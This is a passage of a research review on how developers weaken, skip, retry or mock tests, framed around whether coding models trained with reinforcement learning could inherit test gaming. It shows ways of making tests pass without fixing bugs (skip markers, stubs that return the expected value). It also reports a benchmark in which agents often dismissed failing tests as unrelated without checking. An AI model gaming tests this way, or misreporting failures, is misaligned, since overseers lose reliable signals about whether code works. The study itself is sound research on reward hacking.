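Developers who ignore a failing build can also end up turning off tests. In *Noise and Heterogeneity in Historical Build Data*, Gallaba, Macho and colleagues (2018) found that the project orbeon-forms had 485 broken builds in a row over 423 days. Only about 10% of the commit messages from that period mentioned fixing the build. Shortly before the build passed, a developer began skipping tests, with the commit message "For now, don't run integration and database tests".

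This is the closest any of these build studies comes to a human example of test gaming, although the developer was open about it and may have meant to restore the tests. It also shows what such an example might look like in training data. The commit contains the skip and a vague reason, but the 14 months of failures are in the build logs, which are not part of the repository.

A developer can leave a build failing for a week and lose at most some goodwill, but a model in reinforcement learning gets no reward for an attempt that ends with failing tests. Even if people rarely weaken tests under pressure, a model trained on their code could do so much more often, because every training attempt puts it under pressure to make the tests pass.

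### Telling the server to ignore the failure

A CI server can also report a build as green when part of it has failed. A Travis build often consists of several jobs, each testing the program in a different environment. The project's configuration file can tell Travis that some of these jobs are allowed to fail:

```yaml
python:
  - "3.12"
  - "3.13-dev"
jobs:
  allow_failures:
    - python: "3.13-dev"
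```

Here the tests run on both versions of Python, but a failure on the unfinished version 3.13 does not make the build fail. The build's page still shows the job as failed.

Gallaba and colleagues found this kind of ignored failure in 59,904 of 496,240 passing builds, or 12%. In those builds, a median of 25% of the jobs had failed without affecting the result.

The most extreme build used the setting well. The project rubycas-client was adding support for more versions of the language Ruby and the web framework Rails, and 33 of its 38 jobs failed while the developers worked on this. Once the jobs passed, the developers removed the setting and wrote that builds should now fail on released versions. By contrast, a project called spreadsheet had the setting in its first configuration file and kept it through five years of development. In all, Gallaba and colleagues found the setting on in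 every build of 23 of the 1,276 projects they studied.

The figure for hiding failures in the configuration is far higher than the figure for deleting failing tests, but the two are not directly comparable. A developer adds the setting once, and it can then affect hundreds of builds, whereas each deletion is a separate decision. The ignored failures also may not be test failures. Among the broken jobs that Gallaba and colleagues could classify, all from projects using the Java build tool Maven, only 26% had failed because of tests. Many of the developers were probably using the setting as intended, to try out an environment they did not yet support.

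Data from GitHub Actions give more direct evidence on whether developers edit the configuration to end a failure. When a new commit ended a streak of failures, the changes included the failing workflow's own file in 9.2% of cases, compared with 2.8% between two successful runs. Some of these edits may have switched off a check, but Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues did not sort the edits by what they changed. Many were probably repairs to a configuration that someone had just broken, since edits to the same file were also unusually common when streaks began, at 7.2%.

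A build can also pass by accident while checking very little. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a program that was supposed to block faulty releases automatically. It let a release through although one of its parts had run neither of its two checks and another had run only six of eight, because it treated a check that had not run as one that had found no violations. This went on for two weeks. *On the Illusion of Success* (Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam, 2025) studies similar silent failures in industry, where the CI server marks a job as successful although the job did not finish. Nobody chose to hide anything in such cases, so they are not evidence about developers' willingness to evade tests.

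A model may learn little that it can use in training, even from deliberate misuse of the configuration. In the Qwen Team's tasks, a separate script runs the tests and returns the reward. Editing a configuration file to make Travis ignore a failure would not change the reward unless the script read that file. The model would have to learn the more general idea of changing how the tests run and apply it to something that does affect the script, such as pytest's settings.

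## Flaky tests: reruns, retries and quarantine

When a build fails, a developer can blame the test and run it again. This is often the right response, because a flaky test can fail when the code is fine. But rerunning the test can also hide a real bug, and a model could learn to dismiss any failure this way.

### Why a test passes and fails on the same code

Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, took 22,352 projects from Python's public package index and ran their 876,186 tests 400 times each. Half of the runs used a fixed order and half a random one. The researchers found 7,571 tests (0.86%) that both passed and failed, spread over 1,006 projects (4.5%). They attributed the flakiness to three sources:

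- *Test order (59%).* One test leaves something behind, such as a changed setting, that makes a later test fail. Less often, a test needs an earlier one to have set something up, such as a database connection.
- *Infrastructure (28%).* The machine running the tests has a problem, such as a full disk or a package that failed to install.
- *Everything else (13%).* The researchers examined 100 of these tests and blamed the network for 42 and randomness for 37. Most of the rest involved files, the system clock or timing.

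One of the network cases is a test that looks up an address through an online map service and fails if the service takes more than ten seconds to reply. An example of randomness comes from a library for card games. In simplified form:

```python
def test_shuffle():
    deck = Deck()
    top = deck.top
    deck.shuffle()
    assert deck.top != top
```

One test expects shuffling a 52-card deck to change the top card. A fair shuffle leaves the same card on top one time in 52, so the test sometimes fails even though the shuffle works. Timing can also cause such failures. A test in another project gives code a hundredth of a second to respond, which is usually enough but not on a busy machine. Timing was a rare cause of flaky tests in the Python sample, but earlier studies of Apache and Mozilla projects found it to be the main cause.

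The 59% probably overstates how often developers see the order problem. Gruber and colleagues counted a test as order-dependent only if it was stable in the fixed order and flaky when they shuffled the tests. pytest normally keeps the same order, so many of these tests would fail only after someone added, removed or moved another test.

### What three retries do

Suppose a suite has 100 tests, and each fails 5% of the time for reasons unrelated to the code. If the failures are independent, the whole suite passes with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so nearly every build fails even when the code is correct.

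Many test tools can retry a failing test automatically and accept a single pass. With three retries, the tool reports a failure only if the test fails four times in a row. If a test fails 5% of the time and each run is independent, the probability of that is 0.05^4, or about 0.000006. A suite of 100 such tests would then pass 99.94% of the time.

The retries do the same for a real bug that appears only sometimes. Suppose a change introduces a race condition (a fault that occurs only when two parts of the program happen to run in an unlucky order), and one test now fails 5% of the time. Without retries, the bug would be reported in about one in 20 runs, but with three retries, it would be reported in only one in 160,000. Even a bug that made the test fail half the time would go unreported in 94% of runs. Only a bug that makes the test fail every time, like the `total` function that adds when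 it should multiply, is as visible as before.

Retries also help less than this calculation suggests when failures are not independent. If a server is down for an hour, four attempts within a minute will all fail. Gruber and colleagues found that infrastructure failures often came in clusters.

### How often developers restart builds

Travis CI had a button that reran a build on the same code. For *Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI* (2020), Durieux, Le Goues and colleagues monitored the service from October to December 2019 and recorded 3,286,773 builds. Developers restarted 56,522 of them (1.72%), which is an undercount because the researchers could not detect restarts made within a few seconds or after 30 days. Developers restarted about 5% of the builds that had not passed.

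About 47% of the restarted builds went from failing to passing, but the rate varied with the cause of the failure. When the server had failed to install a dependency, more than 78% of restarts succeeded. When tests had failed, 4,586 of 8,384 restarts (55%) succeeded, and the rest failed again, for the same reason or a different one.

The median pull request with a restarted build took 48 hours to merge, compared with 16 hours for other pull requests in projects that used restarts. The difference may arise because difficult changes take longer to merge and fail more often. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites an industrial estimate that flaky tests take up at least 2.5% of developers' productive time.

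Restarting a build leaves no trace in the repository. Travis also overwrote the log of the original run, so Durieux and colleagues had to save the logs as they appeared. A model's training data might still contain discussion of reruns if pull request discussions are included. The developers of the error-tracking tool Sentry restarted 14% of their builds during the study, and 33 of the project's pull requests mention flaky tests.

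### When a rerun is good evidence

Rerunning a failed test can be sound statistics. Suppose 1% of changes break the feature that a test checks, and the test also fails 5% of the time on good code. If a real fault makes the test fail every time, the probability that the fault is real after *k* failures in a row is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05^*k*):

| Failures in a row | Probability of a real fault |
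|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 99% |

One failure is weak evidence of a real fault, but two more runs are nearly enough to tell whether the fault is real or the test is flaky. Gruber and colleagues similarly found that, for most flaky tests not caused by test order, a single rerun after a failure had at least a 95% chance of passing. It took about 170 runs to be equally sure that a passing test was not flaky, because most flaky tests fail rarely.

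Facebook's *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020) describes a system that estimates, for each test, how often the code or an outside service is really in a bad state and how often the test fails when everything is in a good state. The second number is the test's flakiness score. The system calculates it from results CI has already produced, and pins every retry to the same code and configuration. The engineers assume that every test is flaky to some degree, from well below 1% for unit tests to 10% in some frameworks for testing a whole product.

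They also noticed that developers trust a pass but treat a failure as "merely a hint to run the test again", and they built this asymmetry into the score. If a test can pass on the same code, the system counts its failures as flakiness. A race condition in the product would therefore raise the test's flakiness score, and someone would have to investigate to learn that the test had found a real bug.

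Retrying until green is different because the developer sets no limit and keeps only the last result. A test that passes 5% of the time has a 90% chance of passing at least once in 45 attempts. A careful team fixes the number of reruns in advance, keeps the failures on record, and treats mixed results as a problem to investigate. The restart button on Travis encouraged the opposite because it had no limit and erased the failure.

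Some developers object even to limited retries. In a discussion about adding retries to Go's standard testing library, one developer wanted people to delete flaky tests, "not to mask the flakiness with automatic retries". Keleher, in *its broken not flaky*, argues that calling a test "flaky" encourages people to rerun it, and that a team that relies on reruns will not notice new problems as they accumulate.

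### Quarantine

Large companies also quarantine flaky tests, which means keeping them in the code but no longer letting them block a code change. In *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, Micco (2016) reports that almost 16% of Google's tests were flaky to some degree and that 84% of transitions from passing to failing involved a flaky test. Google reran failures automatically, and developers could mark a test as flaky so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. If a test became too flaky, a tool quarantined it and filed a bug report. Micco acknowledges that quarantining a test could easily hide a race condition, and that developers sometimes dismissed a failure as flaky and later found it was real.

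At Facebook, the owner of a deteriorating test gets a ticket. If nobody fixes the test in time, CI stops using it to check code changes. The engineers regard this as an incentive to fix the test, because a team relies on its tests to stop other teams from breaking its code.

The current *Test Quarantine Process* at GitLab, a code-hosting company, requires an issue for every quarantined test, with a link to the failing run and a description of the failure. A fast quarantine lasts up to three days and a long-term one up to three months. The team that owns the test should post progress every week. After three months, a program proposes deleting the test, and the deletion needs the team's approval.

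To bring a test back, a developer has to find and fix the cause, run the test more than 100 times locally without a failure, and then monitor it for a week. A test that still fails 5% of the time would pass 100 runs in only 0.6% of cases, but one that fails 1% of the time would pass them in 37%. Local runs can also miss problems that occur only on the CI server. Gruber and colleagues cite a study at Microsoft in which only 44 of 315 tests that had been flaky in CI were flaky in 100 local runs. The week of monitoring is probably the more useful check.

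These rules make a quarantine much easier to tell from an evasive skip, because someone has recorded the failure and is responsible for it. Without them, tests often are not restored, as with most of the flaky tests in the Java histories.

### Flaky tests also find real bugs

In *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023) checked whether flaky tests catch faults, which would make them unsafe to ignore. They studied 10,000 builds of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Chromium's CI reruns a failing test up to five times. If any rerun passes, the server labels the test flaky and lets the build continue. If every rerun fails, the build fails, and the researchers counted the test as having revealed a fault.

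Of the 2,343 tests that revealed a fault, 897 (38%) had been flaky in some other build. In 1,766 of the 2,415 failing builds, every test that revealed the fault had a history of flakiness. A team that ignored such tests would have missed the faults in nearly three-quarters of its failing builds. Some of these apparent faults may have been flaky failures that persisted through five reruns, but it seems unlikely that most were.

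The researchers also trained a program to predict from a test's source code whether the test was flaky. When the program classified a failure as flaky, it was right 99.2% of the time, but it also classified 76% of the real failures as flaky. Flaky failures outnumbered real ones by about 94 to 1 in the evaluation data, so a program that classified every failure as flaky would have been right 98.9% of the time without catching any bugs.

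A coding model could make the same mistake. If most of the failures that people discuss in its training data turn out to be flaky, predicting that a test is flaky will work well on average, but it is a bad way to decide whether a particular failure is real.

### What a model could learn from the traces

Here are two traces that flaky tests leave in a repository, applied to the test of the broken `total` function:

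```python
# retried
@pytest.mark.flaky(reruns=3)
def test_total():
    assert total(3, 4) == 12

# skipped
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="flaky, see issue 99")
def test_total():
    assert total(3, 4) == 12
```

The first marker, which comes from a pytest plugin, doesn't help here because the function returns 7 on every attempt. Reinforcement learning would therefore be unlikely to strengthen retry markers as a response to ordinary bugs, though they could help a model whose solution works only some of the time. The skip does hide the failure, and a training script that accepted skipped tests would reward it. The reason given for the skip is false, since the test fails every time, but the file would look the same if that reason were true.

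The evidence that a test is really flaky is usually outside the code. GitLab's *Quarantining tests* has developers put a link to the issue in the quarantine marker, but the failure record is in the issue. A model trained on the code alone could learn to write the marker, and even a plausible issue number, without learning that someone is supposed to investigate the failure first. Reading the test more closely may not help either. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examines 86 flaky tests of complete web applications, and the test code and CI log together were enough to identify a cause for only 36 (42%). One test failed because of a slow feed of price data, which the test code did not show.

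The inheritance claim therefore does not require developers to have been dishonest. Even if every "flaky" label in a corpus were correct, a model could still learn that calling a test flaky is a normal response to a failure. It could then skip tests to avoid fixing real bugs, even though the skips it learned from were legitimate.

### Agents that dismiss failures

Recent coding agents often dismiss test failures as not their fault. In the *FeatureArc* (2026) benchmark, ten agents build a feature in several stages, running their own tests as they go, and hidden tests grade the result. In 367 stages, the agent stopped even though its last test run had failed. In 321 of these (87.5%), it said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It had checked this in only 23 of the 321, by running the same test on the code it started from.

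Some of these explanations were probably correct. The new feature's hidden tests passed in 45% of stages that ended on a failing test, only slightly less than the 53% for stages that ended on a passing one. The count covers any claim that a failure was unrelated or old, so it does not show how often agents blamed flakiness in particular. An agent that leaves a failing test in place and reports it is not gaming the test, even if its explanation is wrong.

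The habit resembles what Micco described among Google's developers, and agents may soon have more opportunities for it. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) reports that 5.2% of agents' tests contained code patterns that can give random results, compared with 3.1% of people's tests. In *Flaky tests*, GitLab gives teams 24 hours to fix the worst flaky tests before it treats the problem as a production incident, and tells engineers to "lean hard on the agents" to write the fixes.

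But the resemblance is weak evidence that the agents learned the habit from developers. The agents in *FeatureArc* were finished products, so they could have picked it up from developers' comments or from later training in environments where some tests failed whatever the agent did.

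## Scans of test code: test smells and heavy mocking

Commit histories and build logs show how developers change their tests. A scan instead searches a single version of the code for weak tests, which is quick enough to do across hundreds of projects. The test files it searches are much like those in a pretraining corpus.

### Where the catalogs come from

A test smell is a recurring design flaw in test code. The idea comes from extreme programming, a style of development in which programmers write nearly as much test code as production code (the code that users run). In *Refactoring test code*, Van Deursen, Moonen and colleagues (2001) described 11 smells from their own experience and ways to remove them. One of them, Assertion Roulette, is a test with several assertions and no messages to explain them, so when the test fails, a developer can't easily tell which assertion failed.

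In 2019, Peruma, Almalki and colleagues added 12 more smells in *On the Distribution of Test Smells in Open Source Android Applications*, drawing on testing guides and the documentation for JUnit and Android. They emailed 120 developers about the new smells in their code, without using the word "smell", and 49 replied. Most agreed that the code was a problem, but some defended it. One developer did not know why a loop ran a test 1,000 times and promised to remove the loop.

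Lists of test smells have kept growing, and *The Open Catalog of Test Smells* combines 127 formal and informal sources. Most scans look for only about 18 smells, because many of the others are hard to define precisely enough for a program to find.

### How a detector finds a smell

A static detector reads source code without running it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *PyNose*, describe one for Python's unittest framework. It works in three steps:

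1. It parses each Python file into a tree of statements, function calls and values.
2. It finds the classes that unittest treats as tests.
3. It searches each class for a fixed pattern for each smell.

The pattern for the Magic Number Test smell is an assertion with a bare number as an argument. The pattern for Redundant Assertion is an assertion that compares something with itself or checks a constant, such as `assertTrue(True)`.

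These rules would miss two of the three ways of weakening `test_total` in the first section. If all the versions were rewritten for unittest, PyNose would label the original a Magic Number Test because it compares `total(3, 4)` with an unexplained 12. The loosened and mocked versions would get the same label. The mocked one would not count as a Redundant Assertion, because `total(3, 4)` and `12` differ as text, even though mocking makes them always equal. Only the skipped version would get a new label, Ignored Test.

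Wang and colleagues checked PyNose against their own labels for 37 test files. About 94% of the smells it reported were real, and it found 95.8% of those the researchers had labeled. But the files contained few examples of the smells that matter most for test gaming. PyNose's perfect scores for Ignored Test, Redundant Assertion and Empty Test are based on three, two and one cases, respectively. It also wrongly reported that two tests had no assertions, because their assertions came from pytest, which it does not support.

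### Most test code has smells

Wang and colleagues ran PyNose on 248 established Python projects and found at least one smell in 98% of the projects and 84% of the test classes. The five projects with no smells were all very small. *xNose* (Paul, Akanda and colleagues, 2024) reports smells in about 80% of 7,159 C# test classes. Peruma and colleagues scanned 656 Android apps and found smells in almost all of those that had unit tests. Earlier studies by Bavota and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite, also found smells throughout the systems they examined, and showed that most smells made tests harder to understand.

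Test smells also last a long time. *An Empirical Investigation into the Nature of Test Smells* (Tufano, Palomba and colleagues, 2016) traced five kinds through 152 Apache and Eclipse projects. Most smells were present in the first version of the test, and a smell had an 80% chance of still being there 1,000 days later.

Developers mostly don't see test smells as problems. Tufano and colleagues showed 19 developers a total of 95 examples from their own projects and asked whether each class had a design problem. In 78 cases the developer strongly disagreed that it did, and they correctly identified the smell in only 2% of cases. One who did see a problem guessed that the code "was written in a hurry and was never reviewed".

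These high rates are weak evidence about test gaming, because most smells concern how easy a test is to read or maintain. A test with unexplained numbers and five assertions without messages can still be thorough. The original `test_total` has a smell by these rules but still catches the bug.

### Smells that mean less is checked

Four of the common smells do mean a test may check less than it appears to. All four come from the 2019 list, and none is among the five that Tufano and colleagues traced, so the older studies help little in assessing them.

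*The Secret Life of Test Smells* has the best counts for Java. Kim, Chen and Yang scanned large open-source systems such as Hadoop and Kafka every six months from 2016 to 2019. The Java column below is their total 2019 count of each smell across 13 systems, divided by the systems' total of about 2.3 million lines of test code. The C# column is the share of test classes in which Paul and colleagues found each smell.

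| Smell | What the detector looks for | Java, per 1,000 lines | C#, share of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown Test | a test with no assertion | 5.3 | 23% |
| Ignored Test | a skip marker | 1.2 | 7% |
| Redundant Assertion | an assertion that is always true or always false | 0.2 | 4% |
| Empty Test | a test with nothing to execute | 0.06 | 17% |

For comparison, Assertion Roulette appears about 12 times per 1,000 lines in the Java systems and in 33% of the C# classes.

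*Unknown Test* is the most common of the four and the hardest to interpret. A test with no assertion still fails if the code crashes, and sometimes the developer only wanted to check for a crash. The assertion may also be in a helper function that the test calls, where a simple rule would miss it. In an example from Peruma and colleagues, the test fetches a list of categories from a web service and prints them. It would pass even if the list were wrong, as long as the request didn't cause an error.

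*Empty Test* is closer to test gaming. In another of their examples, a developer commented out every line in the body of a test that checked a stored password. JUnit runs the empty method and reports a pass. Peruma and colleagues consider this more dangerous than having no test, because a developer who later breaks the feature gets no warning.

Empty tests are very rare in the Java systems, with 141 in all, and Wang and colleagues found them in only 0.7% of Python test classes. The C# figure of 17% is probably misleading, because the same study found empty tests in only 5% of projects, so a few large projects must account for nearly all of them. The study also reports another smell in 0.01% of 310 projects, which is impossible because that is less than one project.

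*Redundant Assertion* covers assertions like `assertEquals(true, true)`. Paul and colleagues suggest that developers often add these while debugging and forget to remove them. The rule catches only the crudest cases and would miss the mocked `test_total`.

An *Ignored Test* is the same thing as a disabled test in the repository histories, and scans add little about why developers disable tests. Kim, Chen and Yang report that ignored tests increased much faster than other smells, but much of the increase comes from one system, the web framework Wicket. Its ignored tests went from 9 to 416 while Assertion Roulette fell from 941 to 184, although the amount of test code barely changed. The detector had probably stopped recognizing most of Wicket's tests after the developers changed how they wrote them. Without Wicket, the rate of ignored tests rose only from about 0.9 to 1.1 per 1,000 lines.

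A falling smell count does not necessarily mean better tests, either. Kim, Chen and Yang examined 292 commits that removed a smell. Developers fixed the smell on purpose in 50 (17%), deleted the test code in 97, and commented code out or added a skip marker in another 7.

So the clearest signs of a test that checks nothing are rare in the Java and Python projects, and the most common sign is ambiguous. A corpus of billions of lines could still contain many thousands of empty tests. But like rotten green tests, empty tests don't show a model how to respond to a failure, so they are weak evidence for the inheritance claim.

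### Mocks, stubs, fakes and spies

The usual detectors have no rule for over-mocking, so research on mocks has developed separately. Testers distinguish several kinds of stand-in:

- A *stub* returns prepared answers, such as a price of 12 whatever the input.
- A *mock*, in the strict sense, also records how the code used it, so that the test can check the calls. In an example from *Mimicking Production Behavior with Generated Mocks* (2022), the test verifies that signing up for a newsletter sends a welcome email exactly once.
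- A *fake* is a simpler version that really works, such as a list in memory that takes the place of a database.
- A *spy* wraps the real object and records the calls while the real code runs.

In everyday use, "mock" covers stubs too, and Python's `Mock` object can do both jobs. The type of test double matters for test gaming because a stub returns whatever the developer told it to return, while a spy still runs the real code and a fake at least has its own logic, which can give a wrong answer.

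Here is a test that depends entirely on its stub:

```python
class Pricing:
    def total(self, price, quantity):
        return price * quantity

def checkout(pricing, price, quantity):
    return pricing.total(price, quantity)

def test_checkout():
    pricing = Mock()
    pricing.total.return_value = 12
    assert checkout(pricing, 3, 4) == 12
```

The test sets the stub to return 12, `checkout` returns that value, and the assertion confirms that it is 12. The test therefore checks only that `checkout` returns what the pricing object gives it. It would still pass if a developer changed the multiplication to addition or deleted the whole `Pricing` class. It would also pass if `checkout` gave the stub the wrong price, because the stub ignores its inputs.

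Whether this is a bad test depends on what else is in the suite. If another test covers `Pricing`, the developer may reasonably want to test `checkout` separately. If no other test does, nothing checks the arithmetic, although `test_checkout` looks as if it does. To check both at once, the developer can delete the line with the prepared answer and use the real object:

```python
def test_checkout():
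    assert checkout(Pricing(), 3, 4) == 12
```

This version fails if someone changes the multiplication to addition, because the result is then 7.

### What developers mock, and why

Spadini, Aniche and colleagues (2017), in *To Mock or Not To Mock?*, studied mocking in three open-source Java systems and one commercial one, the e-learning site Alura. They extended the work in *Mock objects for testing java systems* (2018) to cover how mocks change over time. Of the 4,419 test classes in the four systems, 1,122 (25%) used at least one mock. The share ranged from 15% in the Spring framework to 63% in VRaptor, a smaller web framework. Spadini and colleagues chose systems that used mocks routinely, so the average for all Java projects could well be lower.

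Mocks replaced only 6.7% of the objects and libraries that the tests used. The researchers sorted a sample of 2,178 of these objects and libraries by their role in the program. Developers mocked databases and web services most often, and in Spring they mocked databases 94% of the time. They mocked about 36% of the classes that hold the program's own rules, such as how to calculate a price. They almost never mocked Java's standard libraries.

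Whether developers mocked a class usually depended on the test. Of the 938 classes that developers mocked at least once, about 70% also appeared unmocked in other tests. In the code-checking system SonarQube, for example, four test classes use a component that reads a database. Two of them mock it because they test something else. The other two use the real component, one because it tests that component and the other because it tests a web service that needs a working database.

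In interviews, developers gave mostly practical reasons for mocking. VRaptor's lead developer said that tests with a real database took 40 minutes. A mock can also produce a rare error on demand, such as a failed payment, which might be nearly impossible to trigger with the real service. Mocking a network service also removes a common cause of flaky tests. But in a survey of 105 developers, about half said that slowness was never or almost never their reason for mocking a class. Nearly half regularly mocked classes that were hard to set up or closely tied to other classes.

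The survey also gives some evidence on whether developers mock to avoid failures. Respondents said they almost never mocked the class under test, whereas the mocked `test_total` does. Spring's lead developer would not mock a database when testing the database code itself, because "then we wouldn't know if it actually works". Developers may not admit to bad habits in a survey, but the code, which mostly mocks outside services, fits their answers reasonably well.

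Their objections to mocks were mainly about accuracy and design. One respondent wrote that a developer who mocks is "always guessing" that the real object will behave the same way. If the real service changes, its mock still returns the old responses and the test still passes. All three interviewees said that mocks can hide a poor design, because they make it easy to test a class that depends on too many others. Alura's lead developer tried to use as few mocks as possible, and couldn't remember ever finding a bug with one.

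### How mocks change

If developers often used mocks to silence failing tests, they would add many mocks to existing tests. In 83% of 2,592 cases, the test class had mocks from its first version. In the other 433 cases (17%), developers added mocks later, and some of these additions could have been responses to failures. The researchers checked only when each class first used mocks, so these counts exclude any mocks added later to classes that already had some.

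Developers later removed mocks from 343 test classes. The researchers inspected 20 of these removals. In most, the developer had replaced the mock with the real code, so the test checks more.

They also examined 336 edits to lines that used mocks:

- 164 (49%) were part of work on the tests themselves, such as renaming variables or covering new inputs.
- 113 (34%) followed a change to the mocked class's interface, such as a new method name.
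- 59 (18%) followed a change in how the production code worked internally.

The last group shows the main maintenance problem with mocks. A test that uses the real object passes however `checkout` gets its total, as long as the result is right. A test with a mock may fail as soon as `checkout` calls a different method, even if the result is still correct, and the developer then has to edit the mock. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to make tests pass by changing only the tests. They could also evade a test this way, by editing the mock's prepared answer to match a bug. Spadini and colleagues did not look for such cases.

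This code contains many mocks, mostly in new tests and in place of outside services, so a model trained on it could easily learn to mock too much. To learn mocking as a way to silence failures, the model would need examples of developers mocking code after it fails a test, and these studies give little reason to think such examples are common. All four systems use Java, though, and habits may differ in Python, where almost any function is easy to replace with a mock.

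### Planting faults to see whether tests notice

A scan can find a mock or a missing assertion, but it can't show whether the test would catch a bug. *Mutation testing* measures this directly. Veloso and Hora (2022), in *Characterizing High-Quality Test Methods*, describe how it works:

1. A tool runs the tests on the unchanged program and records the results.
2. It makes many copies of the program and plants one small fault in each, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus. Each faulty copy is a mutant.
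3. It runs the tests on every mutant. If a test that passed before now fails, it has caught the fault, or "killed" the mutant.
4. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests killed.

Suppose someone has corrected `total` so that it multiplies, and the tool makes three mutants that add, subtract and divide instead. The table shows what each test would do.

| Test | Adds | Subtracts | Divides | Killed |
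|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total(3, 4) == 12` | fails (7) | fails (-1) | fails (0.75) | 3 of 3 |
| `total(2, 2) == 4` | passes (4) | fails (0) | fails (1) | 2 of 3 |
| `total(3, 4) > 0` | passes (7) | fails (-1) | passes (0.75) | 1 of 3 |
| mocked `total` | passes (12) | passes (12) | passes (12) | 0 of 3 |

A smell detector would label all four tests Magic Number Test, but their mutation testing results differ. The second test was written in good faith, but its inputs don't distinguish addition from multiplication, since 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4. A low mutation score therefore doesn't mean that the developer was hiding anything.

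Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, is a common alternative measure, but a test can run every line and check nothing. In RxJava, one of five Java projects that Veloso and Hora analyzed, the tests ran 100% of the code but killed only 85% of the mutants.

Veloso and Hora also scored individual tests, counting only the mutants that each test reached, and compared the smells in the best and worst tests. Of the Unknown Tests (tests without assertions) in these two groups, 68% were among the worst. The rest were among the best, which is possible because a test without an assertion still kills a mutant if the planted fault crashes the program. Magic Number Test and Assertion Roulette were more common among the best tests, so it makes sense to leave such smells out when estimating how much test code checks too little.

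Veloso and Hora excluded skipped tests and any test that reached no mutant, so the comparison leaves out some of the tests that matter most for test gaming. A test as heavily mocked as the last one in the table would have no score, because it never runs the code with the planted faults.

The method would also be difficult to apply to a whole pretraining corpus, because the five projects alone required about 16 million test runs on mutants. It would be more practical to check selected commits by comparing the mutation score of the whole test suite before and after the developer edited the tests. A loosened assertion or a new mock would lower the score if no other test checked the same behavior. Deleting an obsolete test together with its feature would not necessarily lower it, because the mutants in that feature would disappear too. A lower score would show that the tests had become weaker,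 but the developer might have weakened them by accident.

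## Developers' own words: debt comments, suppressed warnings and Stack Overflow answers

A scan can show that a test is weak, but not whether the developer knew it. Sometimes a comment shows that they did. In an example from *Understanding Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code*, a developer of the diagram editor ArgoUML commented out an assertion that failed on one file, and wrote above it "uncomment the following to get the failure". The test doesn't check that file, and readers of the code can see why. A model trained on code like this could learn to disable failing assertions, or to disclose when it has done so.

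### Comments that admit a shortcut

*Technical debt* is a metaphor for the extra work that a quick solution causes later. In 2014, Potdar and Shihab introduced the term *self-admitted technical debt* for debt that developers acknowledge in comments, such as "temporary hack" or "FIXME". *Understanding Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code* reports that they found such comments in 2.4% to 31% of the files in four large open-source projects. Experienced developers wrote many of these comments, and an approaching release seemed to make little difference to their number.

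Counting files makes these comments look more common than they are, because a file with hundreds of comments counts even if a developer admits a shortcut in only one. *A First Look at the Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code* instead counted individual comments, starting with 50,000 from the tests of popular Java projects. Developers admitted a shortcut in 615 (1.28%) of the 47,994 comments left after filtering.

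Many admissions stay in the code for years. In Potdar and Shihab's four projects, developers had removed between 26% and 64% of them. *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021) cites two later studies with removal rates of about 57% and 74%. In the second study, the average time to removal ranged from 82 to 613 days. These averages exclude comments that were never removed, a weakness they share with the 39-day figure for re-enabled tests. A missing comment also doesn't always mean the shortcut was fixed, since deleting a file deletes its comments.

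### What developers admit in tests

Developers admit to shortcuts less often in test code than in production code. Across 50 Java projects, *Understanding Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code* reports a median of 4.1 comments admitting a shortcut per 10,000 lines of test code, compared with 10.9 per 10,000 lines of production code. These counts are rough, because they come from an automatic detector, DebtHunter, whose measured accuracy varies widely between studies. A manual check of 506 detections in the same study rejected only 36, but *A First Look* found that only 26% of the comments DebtHunter flagged in its own data were admissions. The two studies may have defined an admission differently.

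Of the 430 comments in the hand-checked sample that the researchers could classify, 120 described a test as unfinished, 42 pointed to a known fault in the production code, and 15 named an input or environment that made the test fail. In the last two groups, which total 57 comments (13%), the developer knew about a failure or a fault, and some responded as the ArgoUML developer did.

Besides the 39 comments about skipped tests, *A First Look* found 26 in which developers admit that a test checks little. One of these reads "kinda sorta wrong, but for testing's sake". At the same rate, the roughly 1.65 million test comments in the 1,000 projects would include nearly 900 such admissions.

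Most weak tests probably have no debt comment. Test smells appeared in 33% of the methods with a debt comment and 34% of those without one. If developers usually admitted to weak tests, the first figure should be higher than the second. This evidence is imperfect because most smells concern readability, but it doesn't suggest that the comments mark where the weak tests are.

### Copied admissions in build files

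Build files tell a computer how to compile, test and package a program. *Characterizing and Mitigating Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Build Systems* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that developers admitted technical debt in 3,424 of 253,555 comments in Maven build files, about 1.4%. In half of a sample of 500, they blamed a limitation in a tool or library. The comments' most common purpose, at 39%, was to record a problem for someone to fix later.

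Developers often don't fix these shortcuts until someone asks. The researchers picked 16 problems that looked ready to fix and sent the developers proposed changes for seven and issue reports for nine. The developers accepted three of the changes and resolved five of the issues. Some of these shortcuts had apparently survived because the developers had forgotten them, much like the disabled tests whose bug reports were already closed.

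Developers also copy debt comments along with the code around them. *Quantifying and Characterizing Clones of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Build Systems* (Xiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that between 62% and 95% of the debt comments in build files had duplicates or near duplicates, depending on the build tool. The most copied comment, "FIXME: insert proper C++ library support", appeared 5,413 times in 237 repositories between 2002 and 2022. The next line of the build script marks shared libraries as unsupported on an old IBM operating system.

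Most of the people who copied that file probably never thought about the shortcut, so a raw count of admissions in a training corpus would greatly overstate how often developers chose to take one, though the comment might still appear thousands of times in a model's training data. Repetition also inflates counts in test code. In *A First Look*, 409 of the first 1,024 admissions came from a single project that generates code from templates, and the researchers had to exclude it.

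### Switching off a warning

Developers can also silence a tool that complains about their code. Compilers warn about risky code as they translate it, linters look for likely mistakes and bad style, and type checkers look for values of the wrong kind, such as text where the program needs a number. In Java, a marker silences a compiler warning:

```java
@SuppressWarnings("unchecked")
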